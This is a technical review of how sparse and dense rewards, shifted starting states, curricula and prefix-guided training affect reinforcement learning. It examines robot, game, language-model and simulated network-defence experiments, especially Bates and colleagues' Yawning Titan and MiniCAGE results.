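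Sowerby and colleagues' experiment on a row of 60 states is weaker evidence for the exponential gap than it may seem. A wrong move there sets the agent back only one step, so even random movement reaches the goal in about 3,500 steps. The step penalty helped instead by making the difference in value between actions larger. At the far end of the row, the best action was better than the alternative by 0.0485 under the step penalty but by only 0.0024 under the goal reward, because discounting had shrunk the goal reward to almost nothing. Smaller differences take longer to learn, even after the agent has found the goal.

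### When the agent starts where it should stay

A stay task might start with ten clean computers in a line, which an attacker then compromises one at a time. A reward for "none compromised" changes after one successful attack, while a penalty for "all compromised" changes only after ten.

Suppose that each attack the defender misses takes the next computer in the line, and that the defender cleans the whole line whenever it responds. The penalty then occurs only after ten missed attacks in a row. This is the same as the earlier chain of ten choices, except that the attacker moves along it.

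| Share of attacks the defender misses | Average attacks until the "none compromised" reward first changes | Average attacks until the "all compromised" penalty first arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1 | 19 |
| 50% | 2 | 2,046 |
| 20% | 5 | 12 million |
| 10% | 10 | 11 billion |

A defender that stops almost no attacks receives the penalty several times in an episode of 100 steps and can learn from it. One that misses half of the attacks receives it about once in 20 episodes. Once the defender misses only a fifth, it will probably never receive the penalty again within the 1.5 million steps for which Bates and colleagues trained their agents on ten-computer networks. It still loses a computer in one attack out of five, but its reward doesn't reflect these losses, whereas the reward for "none compromised" changes with each one.

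The penalty fades whenever a reward responds only to a rare disaster, because each improvement in the policy leaves the agent fewer examples to learn from. Over a million trips, a car that crashes once in 100,000 trips has about ten crashes to learn from, and a car that crashes once in a million has one. Bates and colleagues advise against such rewards for this reason, and the agents they trained on the "all compromised" penalty performed worst of those they compared in Yawning Titan.

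The difference grows with the size of the network. With 50 computers in the line, a defender that misses half of the attacks would wait about 2⁵¹ attacks for the penalty, while the "none compromised" reward would still change after two. But a dense penalty for each compromised computer also changes at the first successful attack. The distance from the start can therefore explain why an agent can learn from the sparse positive reward, but it can't by itself explain why that reward would work better than a dense one.

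The advantage of the "none compromised" reward depends on starting each episode with no computers compromised. Suppose instead that all ten are compromised at the start, that the defender can restore one per step, and that the attacker takes one back on nine steps out of ten. Even a defender that restores a computer at every step makes a net gain of only about one every ten steps, so it needs roughly 100 steps, a whole episode, to earn its first reward. With the same network and reward, the defender's task has changed from staying in the goal state to reaching it. Bates and colleagues acknowledge that sparse rewards work well in network defence partly because each episode begins in or near the goal state, and that other safety-critical domains may lack this property.

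### Moving the start back from the goal

If a task doesn't begin near its goal, a designer may still be able to start the agent there during training. *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020) describes an early version of this approach by Asada and colleagues, called learning from easy missions, in which the agent starts close to the goal and then progressively farther away.

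*Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning* (Florensa, Held and colleagues, 2017) automated the choice of starting states for simulated robots. The method needs one state in which the task is complete. The robot takes up to 50 random actions from there, and the states it passes through become possible starts. After a round of training, the method keeps the starts from which the robot succeeded between 10% and 90% of the time. The robot then takes random actions from those to find new starts, and the process repeats. Each round also includes some older starts so that the robot doesn't forget how to succeed from them.

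The reason for the 10% to 90% band is that the agent learns by comparing better outcomes with worse ones. It learns nothing from a start where it always fails or always succeeds. If the reward is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, its variance is p(1 − p). This is 0.25 when the agent succeeds half the time, 0.09 at either edge of the band, and about 0.001 when it succeeds once in 1,024 attempts.

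Florensa and colleagues tested the method on two mazes and two tasks for a seven-jointed arm, which had to put a tight-fitting ring on a peg or insert a key into a lock and turn it. The reward was 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. For comparison, they used the same algorithm to train robots from starts drawn evenly from a wide area around the goal. They tested all the robots on starts from that wide area.

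The comparison robots succeeded from about 10% of the starts in the ring task and 2% in the key task, and only from positions very close to the goal. The rates were this low even though Florensa and colleagues drew the test starts from collections of states in which the ring was already on the peg in 14% of cases and the key was somewhere in the keyhole in 22%. With the reverse curriculum, the robots learned to succeed from many distant starts as well. When the method kept all starts instead of only those in the band, learning was slower but still better than with evenly spread starts.

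In one of the mazes, some of the comparison robots learned to approach the goal from one side only, even though their starts were spread widely. Their first few successes happened to come from that side, and the algorithm then pushed the policy in the same direction everywhere. The robots could learn only from starts that led to a reward, so the wide spread did not give them a broad range of experience.

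Florensa and colleagues also added a dense reward, a penalty for distance from the goal, to the reverse curriculum. It made little difference on the ring task and considerably worsened performance on the key task. The robot could already learn from the sparse reward near the goal. Far from the goal, the distance was misleading because the arm has to turn the key and push it in a particular order. The experiment covers two tasks with five runs each, but researchers rarely vary both the start and the reward in the same task.

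### Restarts from recorded play

*Adaptive Curriculum Generation from Demonstrations for Sim-to-Real Visuomotor Control* (2019) takes starting states from a recorded demonstration instead of generating them with random actions from the goal, because random actions are likely to miss difficult states.

Salimans and Chen did this for the video game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player must climb ladders, swing from a rope and jump over a skull to get the first key. Random play earns a reward about once in half a million steps. They recorded one demonstration that scored 71,500 points, using a tool that let them rewind the game and correct their mistakes. They started training near the end of the recording. Whenever at least 20% of the attempts matched the demonstrator's score for the rest of the game, they moved the starting point earlier in the recording.

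The agent's only reward was the game's score, and it got nothing for imitating the recording. It eventually played from the beginning and scored 74,500, compared with 41,098 for the best earlier method. It also used a reappearing key that Salimans and Chen hadn't known about. An earlier project had also restarted games from recorded states, but it had not moved the start backwards in order, which Salimans and Chen found essential.

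The result came from a single training run on 128 graphics processors over two weeks. The policy was also fragile, and its average score fell to 8,400 when the researchers replaced 1% of its actions with random ones. The same approach did much worse on two other games, Gravitar and Pitfall, possibly because they are harder to see at the low resolution the agent used.

Go-Explore, introduced in *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020), removes the need for a demonstration. It keeps an archive of the states it has visited, grouping similar ones. It picks a promising state, restores the simulator to it, explores from there with random actions, and adds any new states to the archive. On the chain of ten choices, an agent that had reached the fifth state could restart there and would need only five more correct choices.

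In one test, a simulated robot arm had to pick up an object and put it on a particular shelf, with a reward only for success. Two of the four shelves were behind latched doors. Go-Explore found ways to reach all four shelves. PPO trained for a billion frames without ever earning the reward for success. So did an agent that received a bonus for reaching new states, although it had the same description of the task as Go-Explore and used 50 times as many frames as Go-Explore's exploration phase.

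Go-Explore's first phase produced a list of actions that would fail if anything moved slightly differently. Ecoffet and colleagues therefore added a second phase, in which an agent learns from the successful recordings using a version of Salimans and Chen's backward restarts. The resulting policies put the object on the correct shelf in 99% of trials. For the games, this phase also repeated the agent's actions at random. With such repetition, Go-Explore averaged 43,791 on Montezuma's Revenge, compared with 10,000 for Salimans and Chen's policy. Training with disturbances is a likely reason for the improvement, although the two methods also differ in other ways.

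### Language models that start from partial solutions

A language model working on a hard mathematics problem may need a similar chain of many correct reasoning steps, and an outcome reward depends only on the final answer. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a popular training method, the model makes several attempts at each problem, and the algorithm compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) explains that when every attempt fails, all the rewards equal the average, so the problem contributes nothing to training. If a model solves a problem once in 1,024 attempts and makes eight attempts at a time, more than 99% of the groups contain only failed attempts.

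*Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) finds that, as in the chain, the number of attempts a model needs with an outcome reward rises exponentially with the number of intermediate points it must pass through.

Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reuse your FLOPs*, changed the starting state by giving their model the first part of a correct solution. They took problems that the model almost never solved in 512 attempts and sampled until they had one correct solution to each. They then trained the model to finish these partial solutions, alongside training on the original problems, but did not train it on the given part itself. They chose lengths for the given part that gave the model a reasonable chance of success. On the problems they examined, accuracy stayed near zero until the given part included a key idea, and then jumped.

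A strong alternative to this method, PrefixRL, first trains the model to imitate the correct solutions and then applies ordinary reinforcement learning. PrefixRL reached the same training reward with half the computation, including the computation used to find the solutions. By the end of training, it solved over three times as many of the original problems without help, a gain of more than 45 percentage points. It also did better on problems from a mathematics competition that were not used in training.

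Setlur and colleagues prove that the partial solutions don't change which policy is best, provided they come from correct solutions and some policy the model could learn would produce them. They also construct a worst case in which the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with the length of the solution under ordinary training, but only polynomially under PrefixRL. As with the chain, the argument works backward, with the model learning to finish long partial solutions before short ones.

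They found that training only on problems with partial solutions also improved the model's performance on the same problems without them. This has no counterpart in the chain, because an agent with a separate estimate for every state learns nothing about the first choice by practising the last. A language model uses the same parameters throughout, so what it learns near the end of a solution can change how it starts one. The experiments used models of about eight billion parameters, small by the standards of late 2026, and don't show how far this transfer extends in larger models or other kinds of task.

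The length of the partial solution has to change as the model improves, for the same reason that Florensa and colleagues' starting states do, and *Max Out GRPO Signal* proposes a way to adapt it during training. Another approach keeps the original start and improves the initial policy. In *Learn Hard Problems During RL with Reference Guided Fine-tuning* (2026), the model sees part of a reference solution, writes its own full solutions, and trains on the correct ones before reinforcement learning begins. It can then solve some of the hard problems from the original start often enough to receive a reward.

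### Learning from failed attempts

Hindsight relabelling addresses the shortage of successes without changing the starting state. The agent learns a policy that takes the goal as an input, such as "move the block to this position". If the block ends up somewhere else, the algorithm stores a second copy of the episode with the block's final position as the goal. That copy counts as a success, so the agent learns how to move the block there. On the chain, an attempt that fails after four correct choices becomes a successful example of how to reach the fourth state.

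In their review of relabelling, Vasan and colleagues note that it suits tasks with many possible goals but has had limited success when the agent relies on camera images. It also seems a poor fit for many stay tasks. For example, relabelling an episode that ended with three compromised computers would show a defender how to reach that outcome. Relabelling also can't show the agent behaviour that is missing from all its attempts. If the agent never touches the block, every relabelled episode only shows it how to leave the block where it was.

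### What moving the start costs

Restart methods require that the designer can set the environment to any chosen state. This is easy for a game or a physics simulator, and easier still for a language model solving a mathematics problem, where the state is just the text so far. A hospital, however, can't return a patient to an earlier condition. A company could restore copies of its computers from backups, but the attacker might still remember the passwords it had stolen, so the situation would be different.

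Some starts are also impossible. Florensa and colleagues warn that a small random change to a robot arm's joint angles can put the arm inside another object, so they generate starts by taking random actions from a state they know is possible. This method requires that the robot can get back to the goal from wherever those actions lead, which rules out tasks with major irreversible steps. In the line of computers, choosing compromised machines at random could produce a state in which the last machine is compromised and the first is not, which an attacker who can only move along the line could never reach.

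An agent with a memory needs a plausible history as well as a plausible starting state. Salimans and Chen provided this history by feeding the agent the part of the demonstration just before each starting point. A network defender that starts in the middle of an attack would similarly need a record of the scans it would have made by then.

The starts used in training may differ from those the agent meets in use. This can matter because trained policies are rarely optimal and tend to be better in states where they have had more practice. Florensa and colleagues note that a policy that is optimal for one set of starts is also optimal for another that covers the same states. Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Parallelized Reverse Curriculum Generation*, observe that automatically generated starts can be biased, so that the policy overfits to them or the curriculum takes longer to move outwards.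 They train several agents at once and periodically exchange the parts that estimate returns. The final test has to use the starts the agent will face in use, as Florensa and colleagues' tests did, whichever training method is chosen.

Stay tasks have the opposite mismatch. A defender that always starts with a clean network and becomes good at keeping it clean will rarely see a serious compromise after early training. If a company then installs it on a network where the attacker already holds six computers, it has to act in states it has hardly practised. Starting some training episodes in such states would help, and would also make the defender encounter the penalty for "all compromised" more often. If an episode starts with nine of the ten computers compromised, a defender that misses 20% of attacks has a one-in-five chance of receiving the penalty on the next attack, instead of waiting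 for 12 million attacks. The designer has to decide how often to use these starts, because a defender that spends most of its training on near-disasters may get less practice at preventing them.

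## Sparse against dense rewards in simulated network defence

Researchers who train agents to defend computer networks usually give them a dense reward with many hand-set terms. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical example, in which the agent receives −2 when the attacker compromises a computer, −1 for restoring one and +0.1 for not intervening. Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, of the Alan Turing Institute, tested directly whether a simpler, sparse reward works better.

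The researchers began with *Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents* (2023), which tested several ways of rescaling a dense reward, as well as a bonus for curiosity. They judged the agents only by the rewards earned, and later described the results as inconclusive.

In *Less is more?*, Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025) compared the sparse positive, sparse negative and plain dense rewards, and judged the agents by how many computers were compromised. When the attacker moved first and the defender could only scan and restore, agents trained on the sparse positive reward reached the best possible average, 0.9 compromised computers, on networks of every size from 2 to 50. Agents trained on the dense reward matched this only on the two-computer network, and averaged 7.7 on the 50-computer network. The sparse positive reward also did best in most other conditions, though not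 on larger networks when the defender moved first and had no decoys.

The 2026 study by Bates and colleagues, published at the machine-learning conference ICML, includes the same results, so the two papers are not independent evidence. It adds two more rewards, a random order of moves, a second learning algorithm and a more realistic simulator.

### The two simulated networks

*Developing Optimal Causal Cyber-Defence Agents via Cyber Security Simulation* (2022) introduced Yawning Titan, a simulator that leaves out most technical detail. Bates and colleagues set it up with 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 computers in a line. The attacker always enters at the same computer and can spread only from computers it already holds. It attacks on 90% of steps and never fails. The defender's basic actions are scanning the network and restoring a computer. The extended set adds decoys, which can stop an attack before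 it succeeds.

MiniCAGE is a fast rewrite of CAGE Challenge 2, a public competition for network defenders. *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) describes the original network, which supports a factory and has 13 machines in three subnets. The user subnet has five machines, the enterprise subnet has three plus the defender's own, and the operational subnet has four, including the server that the factory depends on.

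The attacker starts each episode in full control of one user machine, and the defender can never evict it from there. To take another machine, the attacker has to discover it, find out which services it runs, exploit a weakness and gain full control. It aims to reach the operational server and disrupt it. Bates and colleagues used an attacker called B-line, which knows enough about the network to take the shortest route.

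The defender chooses one of 145 actions at each step. "Remove" evicts an attacker that has only limited access to a machine. "Restore" works even if the attacker has full control, but it interrupts the machine's service. The defender can also place decoys or inspect machines.

Emerson, Bates and colleagues (2024) report in *CybORG++* that MiniCAGE runs up to about 1,000 times as fast as the original simulator when it simulates many networks in parallel. The original also had bugs that may have affected what defenders learned. For instance, only certain kinds of attack reliably triggered the penalty for a compromised machine. To check MiniCAGE, Emerson and colleagues ran six pairs of scripted attackers and defenders in both versions and got almost identical rewards.

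### The rewards and the score

The table lists the five Yawning Titan rewards already described beside their MiniCAGE counterparts. Here n is the number of compromised computers and N is the size of the network.

| Reward | Yawning Titan | MiniCAGE |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse positive | +1 if n = 0, otherwise 0 | +1 if no machine is compromised and the attacker is in the user subnet, otherwise 0 |
| Sparse negative | −1 if n = N, otherwise 0 | −1 if the attacker disrupts the operational server, otherwise 0 |
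| Sparse positive-negative | +1 if n = 0, −1 if n = N, otherwise 0 | Both of the above |
| Dense negative | −n | Not tested |
| Complex dense negative | −n − c, where c is 0.5 for restoring, 0.25 for a decoy, 0.1 for doing nothing and 0 for scanning | The standard CAGE 2 reward |

The attacker has a permanent foothold in MiniCAGE, so the condition "no machine is compromised" has to exclude it. Otherwise, the defender could never earn the sparse positive reward. The MiniCAGE comparison also has no plain dense reward, so it can't separate the effect of the standard reward's density from the effect of its hand-set weights.

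The complex dense reward is simpler than Yawning Titan's own reward, which penalises compromised computers only once the attacker holds more than 30% of the network. On a network of ten computers, the attacker could hold three without triggering that penalty.

Bates and colleagues compared all the agents on the ground truth score, which also counts computers that the defender restores before the step ends. The agent's reward and next observation both leave those computers out, so the agent can't reliably tell whether a step included a brief intrusion.

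The best possible average is 0.9 when the attacker moves first. It is still 0.9 if the defender moves first but can only scan and restore, because the attack comes after the defender's move. Decoys lower it to 0 when the defender moves first, since a decoy can be in place before the attack.

### How the experiments ran

Bates and colleagues tested three orders of moves: attacker first, defender first and random. In the random condition, the first two orders alternate from step to step, and chance decides which order comes first. The attacker can therefore move twice before the defender responds, which makes this the hardest condition. Bates and colleagues also consider it the most realistic, because a real attacker doesn't take turns.

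They trained 25 agents for every combination of reward, network size and order of moves, and tested each agent on 1,000 episodes of 100 steps. Training lasted from 0.5 million steps for networks of two computers to 2.5 million for networks of fifty. Across both action sets, they trained 3,750 PPO agents in Yawning Titan alone. They also trained DQN agents there with the extended actions, and used both algorithms in MiniCAGE. They mostly used a standard software library's default training settings and didn't search for the best ones, so better settings might change some of the results.

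### Results in Yawning Titan

The first three columns of results average over all network sizes and orders of moves. The last two cover only PPO on networks of 50 computers with the attacker moving first. All the results use the extended actions, and lower scores are better.

| Reward | PPO average | PPO worst-case score | DQN average | Average, 50 computers | Optimal runs out of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
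| Sparse positive-negative | 2.00 | 2.16 | 1.12 | 0.90 | 25 |
| Sparse positive | 2.69 | 2.87 | 1.48 | 0.90 | 25 |
| Complex dense negative | 6.21 | 6.52 | 5.44 | 10.05 | 0 |
| Dense negative | 6.29 | 6.60 | 3.80 | 12.53 | 0 |
| Sparse negative | 10.29 | 10.90 | 5.98 | 22.84 | 0 |

With PPO, the agents trained on the two best sparse rewards lost fewer than half as many computers as those trained on the dense rewards. The 95% confidence intervals for these two sparse rewards overlap (1.38 to 2.63 and 2.02 to 3.36), so neither is clearly better. Both intervals are well below those for the dense rewards, which start at about 5.1. The penalty for total compromise did worst with both algorithms, as one would expect, because a defender almost stops receiving it as it improves.

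The gap widened with the size of the network. Agents trained on the sparse positive-negative reward lost less than one computer on average on networks of up to 20, and 6.58 on networks of 50. With the dense negative reward, the average loss was already 3.21 on 10 computers, then 8.19 on 20 and 17.78 on 50. (For the complex dense reward on five computers, the paper gives 8.73, which must be an error because the attacker can't hold more than five. The overall average of 6.21 implies about 1.65.)

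In a network of 50 computers with the attacker moving first, every run with either of the two best sparse rewards reached the optimum, but no run with a dense reward did. The best dense run lost 1.89 computers on average. When the defender moved first, 23 of the 25 sparse positive runs and 24 of the 25 sparse positive-negative runs kept the network entirely clean, while none of the dense runs did.

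The random order was much harder for PPO. On 50 computers, PPO lost an average of 18.04 computers with the sparse positive-negative reward, 26.98 with the sparse positive and 32.39 with the dense negative. Runs varied widely, and the best run with each of the two sparse rewards lost only 0.94 computers, whereas the best dense run lost more than 27. DQN did far better. Across all network sizes in the random order, it lost 1.23 and 1.42 computers with the two sparse rewards and 9.30 with the dense negative one. The sparse rewards therefore had an advantage with both algorithms, although a dense reward did better in some conditions.

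The best agents learned very simple behaviour. When the attacker moved first, agents trained on the two best sparse rewards restored a computer on all 100 steps. Those trained on the dense negative reward restored on 88 steps and placed decoys on the other 12, although decoys can't improve on restoring when the attack has already happened. When the defender moved first, agents trained on the sparse positive reward placed decoys on 99 of the 100 steps.

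Few organisations would accept a defender that restores a computer at every step, even when nobody is attacking. The ground truth score doesn't count this disruption, and Bates and colleagues' configuration of Yawning Titan includes no ordinary users. Hicks and colleagues warn that a defender trained without simulated users may learn to protect the network while seriously disrupting normal traffic. The result shows that sparse rewards are better for learning to keep the attacker out, but not that the network's users would accept the resulting policy.

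### How reliable the training was

Bates and colleagues also argue that sparse rewards make training more reliable. They adapted two measures from *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019).

One metric measures how much performance fluctuates during a training run. It is the interquartile range, within a moving window, of the changes between successive evaluations. Using changes rather than raw scores means steady improvement doesn't count as fluctuation. A lower number means smoother training. In Yawning Titan with PPO and the extended actions, the average was about 0.0001 for the sparse rewards and more than twenty times as high, about 0.0024, for the dense ones.

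Some of this difference may come from the scale of the rewards. The measure is defined on episode rewards, and with ten computers an episode's return ranges from 0 to 100 under the sparse positive reward and from −1,000 to 0 under the dense negative one. The same change in behaviour can therefore produce a larger fluctuation under the dense reward. Smooth training can also mean that the agent is learning nothing. The sparse negative reward scored about as well on this measure as the other sparse rewards, although its agents were the worst defenders.

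The second measure compares the 25 runs with one another. For each run i, it takes the average episode reward over the last 20% of training, Rᵢ, and standardises it:

R′ᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ) / σ

The measure is the range of the middle half of these values. It was 0.12 for both the sparse positive and the dense negative reward, 0.19 for the sparse positive-negative reward and 0.31 for the complex dense reward, so it doesn't clearly favour sparse rewards. If μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the same runs, as the formula suggests, the measure describes the shape of the distribution and can't show whether the runs are close together. Doubling every run's distance from the mean would also double σ, leaving the measure unchanged.

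The number of optimal runs is better evidence of reliability because it doesn't depend on the reward's units. In the ten-computer network with the attacker moving first, all 25 runs with the sparse positive reward reached the optimum, compared with 7 for the dense negative reward and 5 for the complex one. A designer using either dense reward would have to train several agents to have a good chance of getting an optimal one.

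### Results in MiniCAGE

The sparse positive reward's advantage over the standard CAGE 2 reward was much smaller in MiniCAGE. With PPO, the scores were 1.29 and 1.41 compromised machines, and the confidence intervals overlap slightly (1.24 to 1.34 and 1.31 to 1.51). The sparse negative reward again did worst, at 2.77. The gap between the sparse positive and standard rewards was similar with DQN, with scores of 1.48 and 1.57. The standard reward had the better worst-case score with both algorithms.

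Bates and colleagues say in their summary for general readers that the advantage of sparse rewards grows with the size and realism of the environment. The Yawning Titan results support this for size. But in MiniCAGE, the more realistic simulator, the sparse positive reward reduced the average loss by only about 9%, while on ten computers in Yawning Titan it reduced the loss by more than 80% compared with either dense reward.

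The agents' behaviour differed more than their scores. The table gives averages per 100-step episode for PPO.

| | Sparse positive reward | Standard CAGE 2 reward |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's privileged access to user machines | 20.64 | 4.20 |
| Attacker's privileged access to enterprise machines | 1.31 | 21.80 |
| Attacker's privileged access to the operational server | 0.33 | 8.12 |
| Successful disruptions of the operational server | 0.28 | 0.03 |
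| Restore actions | 66.33 | 85.58 |
| Remove actions | 15.39 | 3.34 |

The agents trained on the sparse positive reward mostly kept the attacker among the user machines, where it can do the least harm. Those trained on the standard reward fought it in the enterprise subnet, where they used two-thirds of their Restore actions. They also restored more often, even though the standard reward deducted a point for each Restore and the sparse reward deducted nothing. Bates and colleagues take this as evidence that a sparse reward can lead agents to use actions such as Restore sparingly without a penalty. In Yawning Titan with the attacker moving first, however, the sparse agents restored more often than the dense ones, so the effect depends on the task. The sparse positive agents in MiniCAGE also let the attacker disrupt the server about nine times as often as the standard-reward agents did, though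 in only about one episode out of four on average.

Another reason for caution is that the agents trained on the standard reward did far worse than competitors in CAGE Challenge 2 did against the same attacker. The agents averaged −0.99 per step on that reward, or about −99 per episode, and their Restore actions account for about 86 of those points. Kiely and colleagues report that in 100-step episodes, the best entries lost about 11 to 14 points, and two entries that used ordinary PPO lost about 17 and 30. The bugs in the original simulator may explain some of the gap, but given the close match that Emerson and colleagues found, they probably don't explain most of it.

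The standard reward can evidently produce much better defenders than those in this comparison. The MiniCAGE result therefore shows only which reward works better with default settings and 2.5 million training steps. Bates and colleagues didn't calculate the ground truth score of the competition's best defenders, which would have shown how a well-optimised agent trained on the standard reward compares.

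### What is wrong with the standard CAGE 2 reward

Kiely and colleagues write the standard reward as

R = −0.1(H − 1) − S − B − 10I

H is the number of ordinary hosts the attacker fully controls, and the −1 leaves out its permanent foothold. S is the number of servers it fully controls, which here includes the enterprise machines. B is 1 if the defender uses Restore, and I is 1 if the attacker disrupts the operational server. If the attacker fully controls its foothold, two more user machines and one enterprise machine, and the defender uses Restore, the reward is −0.2 − 1 − 1 = −2.2.

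Bates and colleagues criticise the weights on four grounds:

- Every user machine carries the same penalty, although some are easier to attack than others. The same is true of the enterprise machines.
- Losing the operational server costs 1, the same as losing an enterprise machine, although the attacker is then much closer to causing a disruption that costs 10.
- Losing an operational host costs 0.1, the same as a user machine, although it is closer to the server. An attacker that took this route would expose the weakness.
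- Using Restore costs 1, as much as leaving an enterprise machine compromised for one step or a user machine for ten.

The first three flaws may make the reward harder to learn from, but they needn't change the best policy much. The return includes later penalties, so a well-trained agent will protect the operational server more than other machines if losing it usually leads to a disruption, even though the immediate penalties are equal.

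The penalty for Restore is more likely to change it. Restoring a user machine raises the total reward only if the machine then stays clean for more than ten steps, whereas restoring an enterprise machine makes up for the penalty after one. The reward therefore encourages defenders to give up user machines and concentrate on the enterprise subnet, as the standard agents did, even though the attacker has to pass through the user machines to get there. Whether this is a flaw depends on how much Restore disrupts the organisation. Claypoole, Cheung and colleagues (2025) point out in *Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms* that the penalty should depend on how many people are using the machine and what for, but the formula applies the same penalty every time.

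The penalty for using Restore doesn't reliably prevent unnecessary restoring either. Claypoole and colleagues analysed the defenders that came first and third in the competition. About 65 to 70% of their Restore actions were on machines where the attacker had only limited access, so Remove would have worked as well without a penalty. Both defenders usually responded to an intrusion in the enterprise subnet by restoring the machine at once. Even so, Restore made up only about 17% of their actions, compared with 86% for the standard agents in MiniCAGE, which again suggests that the standard agents were poorly optimised.

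The CAGE 2 reward is still in use. Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping*, trained PPO defenders with it, then adjusted the policy's choices to give more weight to confidentiality, integrity or availability. The adjustment still worked on networks of up to 61 machines. They also tried adding those priorities to the reward during training, but this stopped working on the larger networks.

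The successor benchmark, CAGE Challenge 4, has a similar problem. Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, found that it also subtracts a point for each Restore, a penalty missing from the reward tables in its documentation. The penalty applies even when the simulator discards the order because the defender is still busy with an earlier action. It made up 41.4% of the points lost by KEEP, one of the two defenders that researchers most often use for comparison. The other defender scored 50.89 points better per episode, and the penalty accounted for 40.3 of those points.

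Rice and colleagues also tested a defender that followed hand-written rules. By KEEP's criterion, 65.2% of the rule-based defender's Restore actions were correct, compared with 45.6% of KEEP's, and it recovered more machines. But it scored 333 points worse when it sent orders without waiting for earlier ones to finish, and nearly all of the difference came from the penalty for Restore actions. These findings support Bates and colleagues' case for judging defenders by something other than the reward, but they don't show that a sparse reward would train a better defender in CAGE 4.

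### The proposed explanation and the advice

Bates and colleagues conclude that a sparse reward works well if it is aligned with the goal and the agent encounters it often during training. The sparse positive reward has both properties in most of their experiments, and the sparse negative reward has neither.

This explains why the sparse positive reward did better than the sparse negative one, but not why it did better than the plain dense reward. Bates and colleagues argue that dense rewards bias the agent towards worse policies. But in Yawning Titan with the attacker moving first, a defender gets the highest possible return under the dense negative reward, 0, only by having no compromised computers at the end of any step, and this also earns the full sparse positive reward. The two rewards therefore have the same best policy, so the dense agents' failure to reach it must come from how they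 learned. The penalties for actions don't explain this failure, because the complex dense reward did about as well as the plain one on average. Further tests by Bates and colleagues indicate that the sign of the reward isn't the main reason either.

Their practical advice follows from the two conditions. A designer should identify the network states that count as uncompromised, reward the agent for being in them, and check that it receives this reward often. Penalising only total failure is a poor choice, as is using a long list of weights that nobody can justify. The designer should then evaluate the agent with a score that is independent of the reward and counts intrusions within a step. Testing several orders of moves is also worthwhile, because even the usual order is easy to get wrong. Bates and colleagues say the attacker normally moves first in CAGE, but Claypoole and colleagues, who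 recorded the state of each machine in CAGE 2, say the defender does.

Hicks and colleagues give similar advice, based on a November 2025 workshop with 25 specialists from universities, industry and government. They recommend rewards that are sparse, aligned with the goal and within the agent's reach, and advise designers to weigh sparsity against the difficulty of exploration. They also think the main obstacle in the field is how researchers formulate the task, rather than which learning algorithm they use. Bates, Hicks and several of their colleagues contributed to this paper, so it isn't independent support for the experimental results, but it suggests that other specialists find the advice reasonable.

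Hicks and colleagues say this advice applies to episodes that start with an uncompromised network, and Bates and colleagues attach a matching caveat to their own results. MiniCAGE also meets this condition, because the attacker starts with only the one machine that the defender can't take back. The defender can therefore earn the sparse positive reward before it has learned to recover anything.

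## What the network-defence experiments leave unexplained

Bates and colleagues explain their results by how well a reward matches the goal and how often the agent receives it. If frequency matters, the sparse positive reward should do badly when even a good defender rarely earns it. One condition in Yawning Titan comes close to testing this prediction.

### When the sparse reward becomes rare

If the defender moves first and can only scan and restore, the attacker moves last in every step. The network is then clean at the end of a step only if the attacker does nothing, which happens on 10% of steps. Even a perfect defender earns the sparse positive reward about 10 times in an episode, compared with 100 times when the attacker moves first. In *Less is more?*, Bates and colleagues attribute the following scores to this difference. Lower scores are better, and the best possible average is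 0.90.

| Computers | Sparse positive | Dense negative |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.90 | 1.22 |
| 5 | 1.06 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 3.91 | 1.76 |
| 20 | 6.98 | 2.88 |
| 50 | 12.68 | 8.30 |

The dense reward does better on the three larger networks, which fits the explanation. The results for the sparse positive-negative reward fit it less well. Its +1 is just as rare, yet on ten computers all 25 of its runs reached the optimum, compared with 10 for the sparse positive reward and 15 for the dense one. Bates and colleagues give it an average of 14.31 on 50 computers, which would make it worse than the other two rewards, but this must be a misprint because it contradicts two other averages in the same paper. Working back from the average over the three orders of moves gives 1.43. The extra penalty for total compromise may have given agents something to learn from before they could earn the +1.

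Rarity can't explain a second exception, because a good defender can earn the sparse positive reward on every step when decoys are available and the defender moves first. In this setup, DQN agents lost an average of 2.12 computers with the sparse positive reward and 0.77 with the dense negative one. The worst-case scores differ more, at 4.52 and 0.96. The 95% confidence interval for the dense average extends to 2.03, so the difference in averages may be partly chance. Still, the result contradicts the paper's statement that sparse rewards produced the best DQN agents in every Yawning Titan configuration.

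### Separating sparsity from sign and scale

The sparse positive reward is never negative and the dense negative reward is never positive, so the sign of the reward might matter more than its density. Bates and colleagues tested this on ten computers by shifting both rewards. They subtracted 1 from the sparse positive reward, so the agent received 0 for a clean network and −1 otherwise. They added 10 to the dense negative reward, so the agent received +1 for each clean computer. Because every episode lasts 100 steps, neither shift changes which policy is best.

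Shifting the rewards made little difference to the scores, so the sign explains very little of the gap between sparse and dense rewards. With the extended actions and the attacker moving first, the sparse reward scored 0.90 with or without the shift, while the dense reward scored 1.82 in its negative form and 1.64 in its positive form. In the random order, the two sparse versions scored 0.99 and 1.22, and the two dense versions scored 6.33 and 6.80.

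However, neither shift changes the range of the rewards. On ten computers, the sparse positive reward varies by 1 between the best and worst states, and the dense reward by 10. On 50 computers, the dense reward varies by 50. With a discount factor of 0.99, keeping the network clean forever gives a return of 100 under the sparse positive reward, while losing all 50 computers forever gives a return of −5,000 under the dense reward.

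Such large numbers can interfere with PPO. The algorithm trains a policy and an estimate of the return from each state, called the value. Each update moves the neural network's weights along a gradient, the direction that reduces the current error fastest. The software shortens ("clips") any gradient above a maximum length so that one unusual batch of experience doesn't cause a huge change. The library that Bates and colleagues used applies a single limit to the policy and value gradients together.

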